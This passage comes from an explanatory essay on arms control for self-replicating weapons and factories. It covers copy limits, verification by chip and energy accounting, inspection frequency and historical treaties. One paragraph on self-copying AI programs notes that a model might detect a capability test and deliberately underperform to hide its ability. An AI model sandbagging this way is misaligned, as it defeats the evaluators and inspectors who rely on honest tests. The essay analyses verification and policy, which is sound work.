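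**A fixed number of generations.** The first robot carries a number, say five, and gives each of its copies a four. Those give their copies a three, and robots with a zero can't build. This limits the number of generations but not the number of copies each robot makes. If every robot allowed to build makes one copy a month, the fleet after n months with a limit of g generations has

1 + n + n(n−1)/2 + … + C(n, g)

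robots, where C(n, g) is the number of ways to choose g months out of n. With a limit of five generations there are 1,586 robots after one year and about 55,000 after two, compared with 4,096 and nearly 17 million if there were no limit. So the limit slows growth a great deal but never stops it, unless each robot may also build only a fixed number of copies. Another weakness is that a parent has to write a new number into each copy, and a robot that can write a four can also write a forty.

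**Artificial fuel.** A machine that runs only on a fuel not found in nature can't get energy from plants or sunlight, so it stops when its supply runs out. This rule suits microscopic machines, which designers could build around a single chemical reaction. It suits ordinary robots less well, because they run on electricity and an owner could add a solar panel. An enemy could also capture the fuel.

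Jacobstein recommended combining several such controls. Suppose each of three controls fails by accident in one copy in 1,000, and the failures are independent. All three then fail in one copy in a billion, so a fleet of a million copies has about a 0.1% chance of containing a robot with no limit on replication. Combining controls therefore protects well against accidents, but not against an owner who removes all three on purpose.

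An army would have good reason to remove these safeguards, because having to deliver parts, fuel or instructions would bring back the supply line that self-copying robots are meant to do without. If the robots relied on broadcast instructions, an enemy could also stop them by jamming the signal. A civilian factory would lose much less by keeping the safeguards, because it already has a power connection, regular deliveries and someone in charge.

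### What an inspector could see

An inspector on site could learn more about a drone factory than a satellite can. Altmann thought that inspectors could easily see a large uncrewed vehicle's weapons, or the mounts for them, from a few metres away. This would help less with the small drones used in the war in Ukraine, because soldiers can attach a warhead just before launch. Inspectors also could not find every basement workshop. A limit on the number of small drones would therefore be very hard to check, although inspectors could count the output of the largest plants.

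A factory that builds factories would be easier to check, at least at first, because it would still need imported parts. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium to find out whether any is missing, and inspectors could do the same with the chips that control factory robots:

missing chips = chips delivered − chips in store − chips in machines counted

If a plant has received 10,000 chips and inspectors find 1,500 in the storeroom and 6,000 in working machines, 2,500 are unaccounted for. Some may have broken, but others may be in an undeclared second factory. Counting chips becomes less useful as closure rises, and inspectors would have no deliveries to count if a production base made its own chips. They could still measure its electricity use. At about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the rate of NASA's lunar design, a plant that draws 17 megawatts all year could build at most about 1,000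 tonnes of machines from raw material.

How often inspectors would have to visit depends on the doubling time. Between two visits, a hidden stock of self-copying machines can grow by a factor of

2^(I/T)

where I is the time between visits and T the doubling time. With yearly visits, a hidden stock that doubles every year would be only twice as large by the next visit, but one that doubles every month would be 4,096 times as large. Yearly inspections might therefore be enough for factories, which double slowly. They would be useless against the fast microscopic copiers that Drexler and Freitas imagined, which would also be almost impossible to find in the first place.

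Programs are the hardest to inspect, because copying a file requires no factory or deliveries and leaves no scrap. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with a problem that nuclear inspectors solved. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI. Methods for inferring a model's behaviour from its internal workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as proof.

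Inspectors could instead test whether a model can copy itself. Success would prove that it can, but failure would prove little, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. The model might also hide its ability by detecting the test and deliberately performing worse, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* includes in its definition of deception. Even a reliable test would apply only to the version tested, and the owner could change the model afterwards.

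Altmann recognised the same problem in 2005, when he proposed that, if a full ban on armed robots proved impossible, people should make every decision to fire. Inspectors could not check this, he wrote, because the owner could easily change the software and no army would let outsiders read it. He did not consider this a serious objection, since most rules of the law of war can't be verified in advance and instead serve as standards for judging conduct afterwards. That answer is fair for a rule about a single attack but weaker for a limit on self-replication, because there might be thousands of robots to find by the time investigators established that somebody had removed the limit.

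Inspectors could also monitor the hardware that programs run on. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggest restricting computing equipment as one way to enforce limits on military AI. This could work for the largest models, which need data centres, but it would not work for the small models that Anthropic's researchers got running on smart ovens and television boxes.

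### Why some arms agreements held

Lamberth and Scharre found that an agreement is more likely to succeed if states want the limit and can make it work. States tend to want a limit when a weapon is horrible or destabilising and not especially useful. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which do far more harm, because they are so useful. By this standard, robots that copy themselves at the front are good candidates for a ban, because they would be hard to control and much less efficient than factories in the rear. Factories that build factories are poor candidates, because they would be valuable in both war and peace.

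Vague or narrow wording has undone several agreements. The ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released by projectiles, so Germany could technically comply when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. An army could similarly evade a ban on "self-replicating" weapons by delivering one part by truck and calling its robots "autoproductive" instead. Bans without exceptions, such as the one on landmines, have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

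An agreement is also fragile if a state can break it by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon collapsed. A self-copying weapon with a faulty limit on copying could likewise break an agreement by accident, and the other side would have trouble telling the fault from a deliberate violation.

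Lamberth and Scharre think the legal form of an agreement matters less than the fear that rivals will respond in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, whose study of 48 wars between states found that when one side broke the rules, the other almost always did too. Weapons whose numbers double very fast would weaken this fear, because whoever cheated first might soon be too far ahead for the victim to respond. Gubrud, who expected very fast doubling, argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that control would take "unprecedented levels of cooperation and restraint" and would tend to collapse if states kept threatening one another.

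Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, think arms control is not ready for military AI. Companies lead its development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI needs much less physical infrastructure than nuclear weapons and changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. It is also discouraging that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that limits on AI may be premature and that governments could begin by being more open about their military research. These arguments apply fully to self-copying programs but only partly to factories, which need land, power and imported parts. Negotiators would also have more time if the factories took a year or two to double.

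### Is it too early for a ban?

Good rules are hard to write for a machine that nobody has built. Diplomats who tried to limit new weapons around 1900 often guessed wrong about how armies would use them. For example, they banned expanding bullets, which police forces now use because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander. Altmann wanted early limits on many military technologies, but thought that nobody could yet design limits for molecular machines.

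But a rule can state what it forbids without describing the technology. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, without limiting power or wavelength, and it has held since 1995. A similar rule could forbid weapons designed to build more weapons unless a person has fixed the number in advance. It would apply both to a microscopic machine that copies itself and to a robot that scavenges parts from wrecks.

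States also give up the least when they ban a weapon before anyone depends on it. When Altmann proposed his ban on re-usable armed robots in 2005, most armies had none, and he expected that the United States would have to give up the option of arming its Predator drone with missiles. The same ban would now take weapons away from forces in dozens of countries. Lamberth and Scharre list several weapons that states limited before relying on them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed.

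Early agreements may not last, because states easily give up things they don't yet want but may want later. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, and the United States left the treaty in 2002 to build them. A ban on self-copying weapons that also lasted 30 years would cover the period in which automated factories may first become possible.

The Foresight drafters' worry about the 0.01% who ignore a ban is more serious for machines that a small group could build. Jacobstein pointed out that massive violations of the Biological Weapons Convention began almost as soon as states had agreed to it. But armed groups are unlikely to develop a self-copying robot and would probably have to get one from a state. If the few states able to build such robots kept to a ban, armed groups would find far fewer to steal or buy. A ban would do much less against self-copying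 programs, since anyone can already download a capable model.

The hardest objection to answer is that a full ban on self-replication would also cover civilian factories that build factories. These could make goods very cheap, and the Foresight drafters hoped that molecular manufacturing would bring material abundance to the poorest four-fifths of humanity. A country that gave up such factories would fall behind those that did not. A ban only on machines that copy themselves outside fixed sites would avoid most of these losses because, as Phoenix and Drexler argued, manufacturers don't need self-copying machines that roam. But it would still allow the factories that could multiply weapons fastest.

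Regulating self-copying factories like the chemical industry would be more useful than banning them. The Foresight Institute argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing is more like chemical technology than like chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows an ordinary chemical industry but lets inspectors visit its plants, and the convention's inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. States could likewise allow self-copying factories, open them to inspectors and limit the weapons they make. This would be easiest to start while there are few such factories, because inspectors could visit every one.
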